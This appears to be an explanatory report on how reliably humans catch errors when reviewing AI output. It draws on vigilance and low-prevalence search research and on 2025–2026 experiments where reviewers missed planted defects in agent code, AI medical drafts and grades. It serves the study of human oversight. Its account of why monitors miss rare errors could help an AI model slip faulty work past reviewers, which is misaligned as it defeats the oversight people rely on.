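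The trial randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to be read in either opposite orders or the same order. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the batches were read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they were read in the same order. The researchers had hoped for an increase of 0.05 percentage points, or one more cancer found per 2,000 women. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of that size.

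This result alone doesn't show that readers stay alert, because a batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes and, at most of the centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. But the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid that decision. Within a batch, the first reader's odds of finding a cancer were nearly identical for the first and the fortieth woman. The share of women recalled for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers were raising fewer false alarms.

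In a 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to examine longer sessions, because many readers went through several batches in a row. They also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a clear result, which gives a better measure of misses. Across 200 mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, they found no significant change in cancer detection, but the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same trends appeared whichever end of the batch the reader started from, so they weren't due to harder cases coming first.

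A Norwegian study of 610,104 women seems to contradict this. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detection fell by about 5% from its level in the first ten, while false alarms fell by 19%. Per 1,000 women, that is 0.2 fewer cancers found and 10 fewer false alarms.

But the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimate that every five extra mammograms multiply the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 mammograms, or 20 such steps, this compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. The English data are therefore consistent with no decline or with one as large as Norway's. They do rule out the steep decline that people might expect from Mackworth's clock.

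### Why the decline may not appear at work

An observer whose mind wanders when the clock hand jumps misses the jump for good. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, so readers who notice they've drifted off can look again. Reviewers can also look again at a draft or a code change, whereas watching an agent work live is more like watching the clock.

Readers in the English programme also set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. Laboratory studies generally find that breaks reduce the decline, though some do not. The readers were experts who each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that such experts can pick up useful information from an image at first glance. Searching faster may therefore reduce their accuracy less than it would a novice's. They may also care more about finding a cancer than laboratory volunteers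 care about watching a clock hand.

Double reading is a less likely explanation, because the English researchers also measured the first reader alone, and that reader's detection held up as well. A second reader could hide the first reader's lapses in a programme's overall figures by catching some of the misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the second reader added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first reader had found, along with more false alarms.

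The readers' starting point may matter more. At the beginning of a session they recalled almost 5% of women, although fewer than 1% had cancer, so most of the recalls were false alarms. When the readers began to require stronger evidence for a recall, they mainly eliminated false alarms. A reviewer who starts the day objecting only to blatant errors raises fewer false alarms to begin with, so the same shift would let through more faulty items.

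### An hour at the X-ray machine

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested that limit in an hour of simulated screening. One group had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without a break. Neither group's performance fell, but the group with breaks reported less distress.

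In one field study, airport screeners became less accurate over a session only when images arrived quickly. Airports project images of fake weapons onto real bags and record whether screeners spot them, so misses can be measured during real work. Buser and colleagues summarise a 2016 study of such records by Meuter and Lacherez. At up to 5.4 images a minute, detection held steady for half an hour. At faster rates, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate more than doubled.

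Buser and colleagues ran their own four-month study in 2,376 sessions at an international airport. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Overall, the two groups detected nearly the same share of fake threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection again fell only when the load was high. The published coefficients imply that at high load (one standard deviation above average), a typical screener's detection rate falls from about 87% early in a session to 81% late in it. At low load, it stays the same or rises slightly.

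This pattern is evidence against boredom as the cause, since bored screeners should do worst when few bags come through. It doesn't quite fit resource theory either, because screeners got faster as the session went on. Buser and colleagues think the best fit is Rubinstein's account, in which people hurry to save effort when they have a lot to get through.

The study provides limited evidence about full-hour sessions because the average session in the long group lasted 35 minutes, and screeners could stop when they felt tired. The records from minute 50 therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. An employer who required everyone to screen for an hour might get worse results.

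### Breaks, session limits and speed caps

Breaks seem to do more for comfort than for accuracy in image inspection. Besides the 2020 experiment, Buser and colleagues cite one in which novices took ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked during an hour of simulated screening. The schedule made no difference to performance. In breast screening, readers had a higher recall rate after 20 minutes or more away, with more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers found. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers choose their own breaks and keeping interruptions to a minimum. That advice makes sense for experts who pace themselves, but it would be risky to apply it to someone approving a stream of agents' requests that other people are waiting for.

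The evidence suggests that Europe's 20-minute session limit is stricter than necessary at an ordinary pace. Buser and colleagues propose 30 to 40 minutes for baggage screening, subject to trials at other airports. Their screeners said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average and that about 32 was ideal. A limit that depends on pace would fit the results better than a single number, since half an hour of screening harmed performance only at high load.

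Caps on reviewing speed have a plausible basis but have had little direct testing. Ivanovic and colleagues report that the UK's Royal College of Radiologists recommends at most six CT or MRI scans an hour, and at most two complex ones, while the Japanese guideline is four an hour. Over nine hours, these allow 54 and 36 scans. They want a limit of 19 to 26 per shift and say that 19 could cut errors by 57%, but the fall in their own figures, from 2.36 to 1.34 per 1,000, is 43%. Even this assumes that volume causes the whole difference, which a comparison of naturally busy and quiet shifts can't establish. A limit of 19 would also be expensive, because a department that now averages 57 scans a shift would need three times as many shifts.

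A cap on load helps more when people would often exceed it. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, load was high for only 15% of images, so preventing high load would have barely changed the overall catch rate. Differences between individual screeners accounted for far more of the variation in detection than load and session length did. A cap would help more on a team that reviews most of its items in a rush before each release.

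The ratings in the table's last column are judgements based on how people do each task. Patent examination is the only one of these jobs that consists mainly of reading text.

| Pressure | Direction and size of effect | Strength of evidence | Resemblance to reviewing AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less time per item, scans | Major misses rose from 10% to 27% of CT scans at about double speed | Weak: a direct experiment, but with five radiologists | Moderate: expert judgement, but of images |
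| Less time per item, documents | Senior patent examiners, who get fewer hours, had a 29% higher grant rate | Moderate: 1.4 million applications, but not every extra grant is an error | High: long technical texts, with approval as the default |
| More items per shift | Recorded errors rose from 1.34 to 3.03 per 1,000 scans between the quietest and the busiest well-sampled shifts | Moderate: consistent with a matched study, but most errors go unrecorded | Moderate: a long queue of varied cases |
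| Longer sessions at the reviewer's own pace | Cancer detection fell by 0% to 5% over 100 mammograms, and false alarms fell too | Strong for mammograms: over a million women in England and 610,104 in Norway | Moderate: rare errors and items that stay on screen, but highly trained readers |
| Longer sessions at a fast pace | Detection of fake threats fell from 94% to 87% in 30 minutes | Moderate: field studies found the same pattern, with few sessions near an hour | High for rapid approval of agents' actions, low for careful reading |
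| Longer sessions watching for brief signals | Detection fell after about 30 minutes | Strong in laboratories, mixed in real radar work | High for watching an agent live, low for reading a finished draft |

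## How rare errors and reliable AI change accuracy

Even with plenty of time and short sessions, reviewers may miss more errors at work than in a test, because errors at work are rare. Wolfe notes that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, while a typical laboratory search experiment has a target in half or all of its trials.

Unlike someone reading mammograms, a reviewer who seldom finds errors in AI output also learns that the AI is usually right, and may conclude that it needs less checking.

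### Missing what rarely appears

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that loosely resembled X-rayed baggage. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it appears even when people can study each image for as long as they like.

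Detection can also depend on how often a particular kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

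An overall base rate of errors can be misleading when some kinds of error are much rarer than others. Suppose one draft in ten has a wrong date and one in 5,000 contains a leaked password. The overall base rate is about 10%, but a catch rate based mostly on wrong dates is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch leaked passwords.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

The experiment most relevant to testing reviewers took place in a US hospital and is reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). The researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100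 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

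This comes close to comparing a load test with a calm test on the same items. It can't show that rarity caused the whole difference, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, since radiologists should try harder for what seem to be real patients. But people may also concentrate harder when they know someone will score them. Radiologists may also be readier to flag a case in the laboratory, because a false alarm there doesn't send a woman for more tests, as it does in the clinic.

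From the pooled rates, sensitivity (d') is 1.79 in the laboratory and 1.37 in the clinic, while the criterion (c) rises from −0.28 to 0.16. The radiologists would have missed about 23% of the cancers if only the criterion had changed, and about 17% if only sensitivity had fallen. These figures are rough because they rest on 50 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's miss rate alone runs from 19% to 44%.

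Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of X-rayed bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the screeners had already checked three sets by then.

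A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists by Gur and colleagues found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, but its measure of accuracy is unaffected by changes in criterion. Evans and colleagues note that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that the radiologists' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion.

### Why people miss rare targets

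Most researchers attribute the effect at least partly to a stricter criterion, meaning that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets appeared in 1% to 30% of trials with their performance when targets appeared in 40% to 60%. When targets were rare, the criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, and sensitivity showed no reliable change. The shift was about as large for professionals as for novices.

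The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers don't publish unimpressive results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

People may also stop searching too soon. Donnelly and colleagues report that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking study in which 76% of misses involved targets that people had never inspected. But early stopping can't be the only cause. Becker and colleagues had some participants watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes, with no way to end the search early, and the low prevalence effect was about as large as for still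 images. They suggest that when targets are rare, an object has to stand out more before people examine it.

Fleck and Mitroff attribute the effect to habit, saying that after pressing the "absent" key hundreds of times, people press it again before they can stop themselves, even though they have seen the target. To test this, they had 20 people search for tools among other objects and let half of the participants correct their previous answer. When 50%, 10% and 2% of images contained a tool, people who couldn't correct their answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, respectively, while those who could missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

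Fleck and Mitroff concluded that corrections eliminate the effect because the differences between 4% and 10% weren't statistically significant. But with ten people in the group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, add that other researchers failed to reproduce the result and that Mitroff later co-wrote a paper reporting the effect.

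An experiment with the opposite imbalance also counts against habit as a full explanation. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the experiment's abstract, which reports that when 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms but didn't answer "present" any faster. If the effect came purely from fast, habitual key presses, they should have sped up.

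Signal detection measures can't show why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. In Fleck and Mitroff's group that couldn't correct its responses, the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as the target tools became rare. Together with the rise in misses, this gives a sensitivity (d') of 3.74 in both conditions and a criterion (c) that rises from 0.59 to 1.37. By these measures, only the criterion changed, but Fleck and Mitroff attribute most of the extra misses to hasty key presses. An organisation that finds a higher c among its reviewers would still need to find out whether they are reading less, demanding more evidence or clicking "approve" out of habit. An undo button would help only with habitual clicking, and it wouldn't help once an agent has deleted the files.

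### The role of feedback

In the meta-analysis, the criterion rose more in experiments that gave people feedback on their answers after every trial. Caruso and colleagues think this happens because each confirmed "absent" answer reminds people how rare the targets are. They conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in jobs with little or no feedback.

Reviewers of AI output seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them. But the feedback they do get is probably lopsided. A developer who blocks a correct change soon hears from the colleague who wrote or needed it, while one who approves a faulty change may learn of the fault months later or never. This would raise the criterion even if nobody told the developer the base rate.

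Feedback isn't necessary for the effect either. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, but they told people in advance how common the tools would be. The effect seems to depend on how common people believe the targets are, and reviewers can form that belief from experience or from a vendor's accuracy figures.

### From images to text and decisions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. In the closest well-known experiment with text, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had volunteers each handle 300 emails in a simulated office job. Cyberattacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, much as in image search. But at 1%, each person saw only three attacks, so individual results must have been very noisy.

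In tasks that involve more judgement, the effect of rarity often depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Papesh and colleagues in which people decided whether two photographs of strangers showed the same person. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback on their accuracy. Experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells gave a similar result. Without feedback, rarity did not reliably raise the criterion.

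Levari and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. They asked people to sort coloured dots, judge whether faces looked threatening, and decide whether proposed scientific experiments were unethical. As clear cases became rarer, people began to include borderline cases they would previously have let pass. Later work by Lyu and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues also summarise, reproduced this effect when people got no feedback, but people's criterion became stricter when they did get feedback.

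Of the tasks in Levari's work, judging research proposals most resembles reviewing AI output, because people applied a vague standard to a written description. A reviewer deciding whether an agent's behaviour is "concerning" faces a similar task, and may start objecting to milder cases if serious misbehaviour becomes rare. The same result may not apply to a reviewer looking for a wrong figure in a contract, who has a much clearer target and is probably more at risk of the usual low-prevalence effect.

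### When the machine is usually right

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right, whereas the low-prevalence effect can occur without any machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated automation complacency in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. The first group detected far fewer of the system's failures.

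Participants did much better when watching the automation was their only job. This suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention among several tasks. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

Both findings cast doubt on calm tests, in which checking is usually the participants' only job. Frequent errors in a test also make the AI look unreliable, which gives participants a reason to stay suspicious. The same people might check much less after three months without an obvious AI mistake. A test held in the first week with a new tool has a similar weakness, because reviewers haven't yet learned to trust it.

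### When checking less makes sense

Complacency sounds like a failing, but if errors are rare enough, checking every item carefully costs more than it saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking an AI draft. In this model, a share q of drafts contains an error. If there is one, the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find it, and the chance of finding it within V minutes follows the same kind of curve as in the earlier example of reading time:

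1 − e^(−V/κ)

Fixing an error during review costs R minutes, and an error that gets through costs a larger number, C, to deal with later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. The chance that it turns up an error is roughly (q/κ)e^(−V/κ), and each error found saves C − R minutes. Multiplying these and setting the result equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

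V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R)

If the error rate is below q†, the best checking time is zero. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and C is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. With these values, the formulas give the following results for a reviewer who knows the true error rate.

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
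| One in 3 | 18.4 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| One in 10 | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| One in 50 | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| One in 100 | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| One in 1,000 | None | 0% | 1 |

The same sensible reviewer would catch 97% of errors in one job and none in another. Even so, at most 8.5 errors get through per 1,000 outputs, because the AI makes fewer errors in the jobs where the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. A low catch rate therefore doesn't always mean the process is bad, but an organisation whose reviewers have a low catch rate shouldn't describe human review as the safeguard.

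Similar reasoning applies to how much evidence a reviewer demands. In signal detection theory, with p for the base rate, the criterion that minimises the total cost of errors is

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

In the first section's example, reviewers had a d' of 2.93 in the calm test. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best criterion for these reviewers catches 89% of faulty items when a third of items are faulty, but 19% when one in 1,000 is. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at one in 1,000 catches 93%. Whether it makes sense to let rare errors through therefore depends on how bad they are.

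One weak point in the argument for checking less is that, in practice, reviewers may not bear the full consequences of the errors they miss. If a missed error takes 600 minutes of the organisation's time but only 60 of the reviewer's, the reviewer's own threshold for checking in Lijo's example rises from 0.85% to 10%, and checking drafts with a 5% error rate is no longer worth the reviewer's time.

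Reviewers can also misjudge the error rate. Someone who believes that one draft in 100 is faulty, when one in 10 is, would check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and miss about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. Time records would show only that this reviewer works fast. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts carefully and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, and few reviewers who have stopped checking will have done that.

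Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short financial briefs and could look up the original figures, with a stated cost for each lookup and each missed error. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs and let wrong figures through in 22.5% of the 40. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help.

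This result supports the prediction that misplaced trust leads to less checking and more misses. As Lijo acknowledges, it is weak evidence about people. The AI had explicit costs in its instructions, and it usually checked everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually as the model predicts.

The nearest human evidence that Lijo discusses is an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 finished faster but were correct only 70.6% of the time, or 60.0% if they had also received an introduction to prompting. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have thought that careful checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment. Lijo notes that the published data don't distinguish between these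 explanations.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

Many of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in laboratory tests, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect. Showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't make them search more thoroughly. Video-recording them improved detection overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. Organisations should therefore not expect too much from imposing a minimum reading time on reviewers.

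Bursts of frequent targets work better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 extra bags, half of which contained targets, and gave feedback only on the extra bags. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who check for cervical cancer, found some gain in sensitivity. However, the benefit fades within a few dozen trials, and the bursts in the original experiment increased the workload by 40%.

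Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets out instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 "probe" displays, each with a T and followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets that people found, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when people searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. Eye tracking suggested that the probes drew attention towards shapes that resembled the probed letter. Reviewers who often see planted errors in dates might likewise get better at spotting wrong dates but not leaked passwords.

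The probes also changed the task considerably by raising the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a stream with one error per 1,000 items, an organisation would have to add about 332 faulty items to every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%.

Adding that many might still make sense if it replaced a second reviewer. Chen and Howe tested this idea with volunteers doing a simplified version of breast screening. In one arrangement, two people independently searched every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the searchers spent the time saved on extra "catch trials" that always contained a target, which raised the target rate from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, catch trials produced more hits and more false alarms than double reading, with about the same sensitivity. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical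 trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial searchers, so a modest advantage for either arrangement could have gone undetected.

Double reading has had mixed results. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors will get past both. But Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, so a second search helped little. A later experiment with mammograms found fewer misses with two readers, and second readers also found extra cancers in real breast screening. Double reading also produces more false alarms if either reviewer can block an item. Two reviewers who each wrongly stop 5% of sound items will together stop almost 10% if their mistakes are unrelated.

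Another way to use two people is to have each look for a different kind of target, which reduced misses of rare targets in an experiment by Menneer and colleagues (mentioned in Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*). For AI output, one reviewer might check a code change for security holes while another checks whether it does what the user asked. This split should also make both reviewers less likely to overlook the same thing for the same reason, though it leaves only one person looking for each kind of error.

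Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested rewards by having people search for three targets that appeared at different rates. When finding the rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Earlier experiments on rewards had conflicting results.

Appeals to motivation have had uneven results too. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, asked untrained volunteers to search for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Some volunteers were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't change significantly. When volunteers received false feedback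 about both kinds of error, they raised more false alarms without catching any more cancers. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not those searching mammograms. Explaining the medical importance of the task reduced misses.

An employer can't keep lying to its reviewers about their performance, but it can tell them the truth about the consequences of missing an error. Most of the successful remedies make people more willing to object, which also produces more false alarms. Those may well be worth accepting when missing an error would be serious, provided the organisation has enough staff to deal with them.

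### Why a catch rate doesn't carry over

Suppose a third of the items in a calm test contain errors, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. If only one item in 1,000 is faulty on the job, the organisation can't claim a 90% catch rate there.

It can't apply a standard correction either. When targets fell from 50% of cases to 1% or 2%, the miss rate rose about 4.3-fold in the 2005 experiment, 3.1-fold in Fleck and Mitroff's and 2.5-fold among the radiologists. Multiplying the calm test's 10% miss rate by these factors gives 25% to 43%. The face-matching results suggest the miss rate might barely change if reviewers get no feedback, while players of the phone game missed 73% of the rarest items. Most low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few had them in less than 1%, so there is little evidence about work with one error per 1,000 items.

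The false alarm rate from a calm test is just as hard to apply to real work. It will probably be too high, because people who expect many errors object more readily, and an organisation that uses it to plan staffing may hire more people than it needs to handle objections.

A test with frequent errors can still help in choosing reviewers. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter that appeared in 50% of displays in one block and 10% in another. Students who did well when the letter was common also tended to do well when it was rare, with a correlation of 0.67. However, a test using only the common letter would still overstate how many rare targets they find.

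Measuring the catch rate itself takes a long time because errors must be nearly as rare in the test as they are at work. At one error per 1,000 items, reviewers would have to check about 50,000 items to encounter 50 natural errors. Planting errors speeds this up but also makes them more common. Evans and colleagues kept cancers to about 1% of the mammograms and needed nine months to place 50 of them.

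## What tests of people reviewing AI output have found

In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, people checked AI output or an agent's proposed actions, some of which the researchers knew to be wrong. The reviewers typically missed between a quarter and three-quarters of the errors, even though errors were common and there was no queue to get through.

### Faulty code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small features with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, its code passed the checks but had a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They moved on once the checks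 passed and they were satisfied. They had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a catch, so asking reviewers how confident they are would do little to reveal what they missed. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

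In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked something beyond the automatic checks, which had passed. In 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

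In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code handled the supplied example correctly. A reviewer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance when it should have been zero. A log showing that someone ran a test is therefore of little use unless it also records what they tested.

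The catch rate depended on the defect, ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refunds. An organisation could therefore largely set its catch rate by choosing which errors to plant. Skill probably mattered too, since beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

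Participants also improved after the researchers showed them their results, from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, but suspicion probably explains some too. The 28% seems the better guide to ordinary work, where developers aren't regularly told which of their recent features were faulty.

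A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure renewed people's attention and that one success undid it. But participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the extra attention had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39% instead of falling to 9%. Only six people had the correct task in between, so chance could easily account for part of the drop.

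### Why the extra time may not be the cause

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Because participants chose how long to spend, this difference doesn't show that giving everyone eleven minutes would raise the catch rate.

Someone who spotted the refund problem had to correct the code and test it again, while someone who missed it moved on to the next task. If the repair took five minutes, both people spent the same time looking. A lucky test in the first minute might also make someone suspicious, and the suspicion would then cause the longer review. More skilled or conscientious people might take longer and catch more, although the link between time and catches remained when the researchers allowed for repeated observations of the same person.

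To settle the question, a researcher would have to assign the time at random, for example six minutes to half the participants and eleven to the rest, and record both when each person first noticed the defect and when they finished fixing it.

Taking longer may not help people catch an AI's errors. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 online participants diagnose an invented disease in cartoonish 3D creatures. They judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was wrong about 12 of them. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered a £1.50 bonus for accuracy, and told the other that it was life-threatening and offered £4.50. When they had the AI's advice, the second group took longer than the first over each diagnosis, but they gave the wrong final answer more often when the AI was wrong.

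Johnson concludes that when the stakes were raised, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the published coefficients seem to support a weaker claim. In the low-stakes group, each additional standard deviation of deliberation time was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct first answer when the AI disagreed. In the high-stakes group, that odds ratio was about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), meaning that deliberation time had no relationship to whether people kept a correct answer. The participants were novices with little way to verify a diagnosis, and a developer who can run the code would probably benefit more from extra time.

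### Experts checking messages, ratings and grades

Doctors did worse than the programmers in a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

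Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty AI drafts unedited. They edited roughly another 30% without properly correcting the error. A clinic that took any edit as proof of careful reading would count those edited replies as reviewed.

In another experiment, teaching experts formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, an advantage that few reviewers have. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested an AI that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten qualities by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, but the researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

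The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 usable planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale.

The overall rates correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.13 and a criterion (c) of about 0.72. If the same experts had objected more readily, with c at zero, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly disputed 29% of the correct scores.

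Dong and colleagues note that experts who spotted a planted error rarely changed their own score. That's usually the right response here, because someone who has already given a video a sensible score should ignore a bad suggestion. A doctor who opens a finished AI draft has no earlier answer of their own, so this experiment may overstate how well people do when they see the AI's work first.

Reviewers can also miss errors they don't know enough to recognize, however much time they have. The narrator of a video on cell division put DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI noticed the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge it.

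The largest of these experiments tested whether people treat a mistake differently when they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the score was always wrong. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the other half that an AI had.

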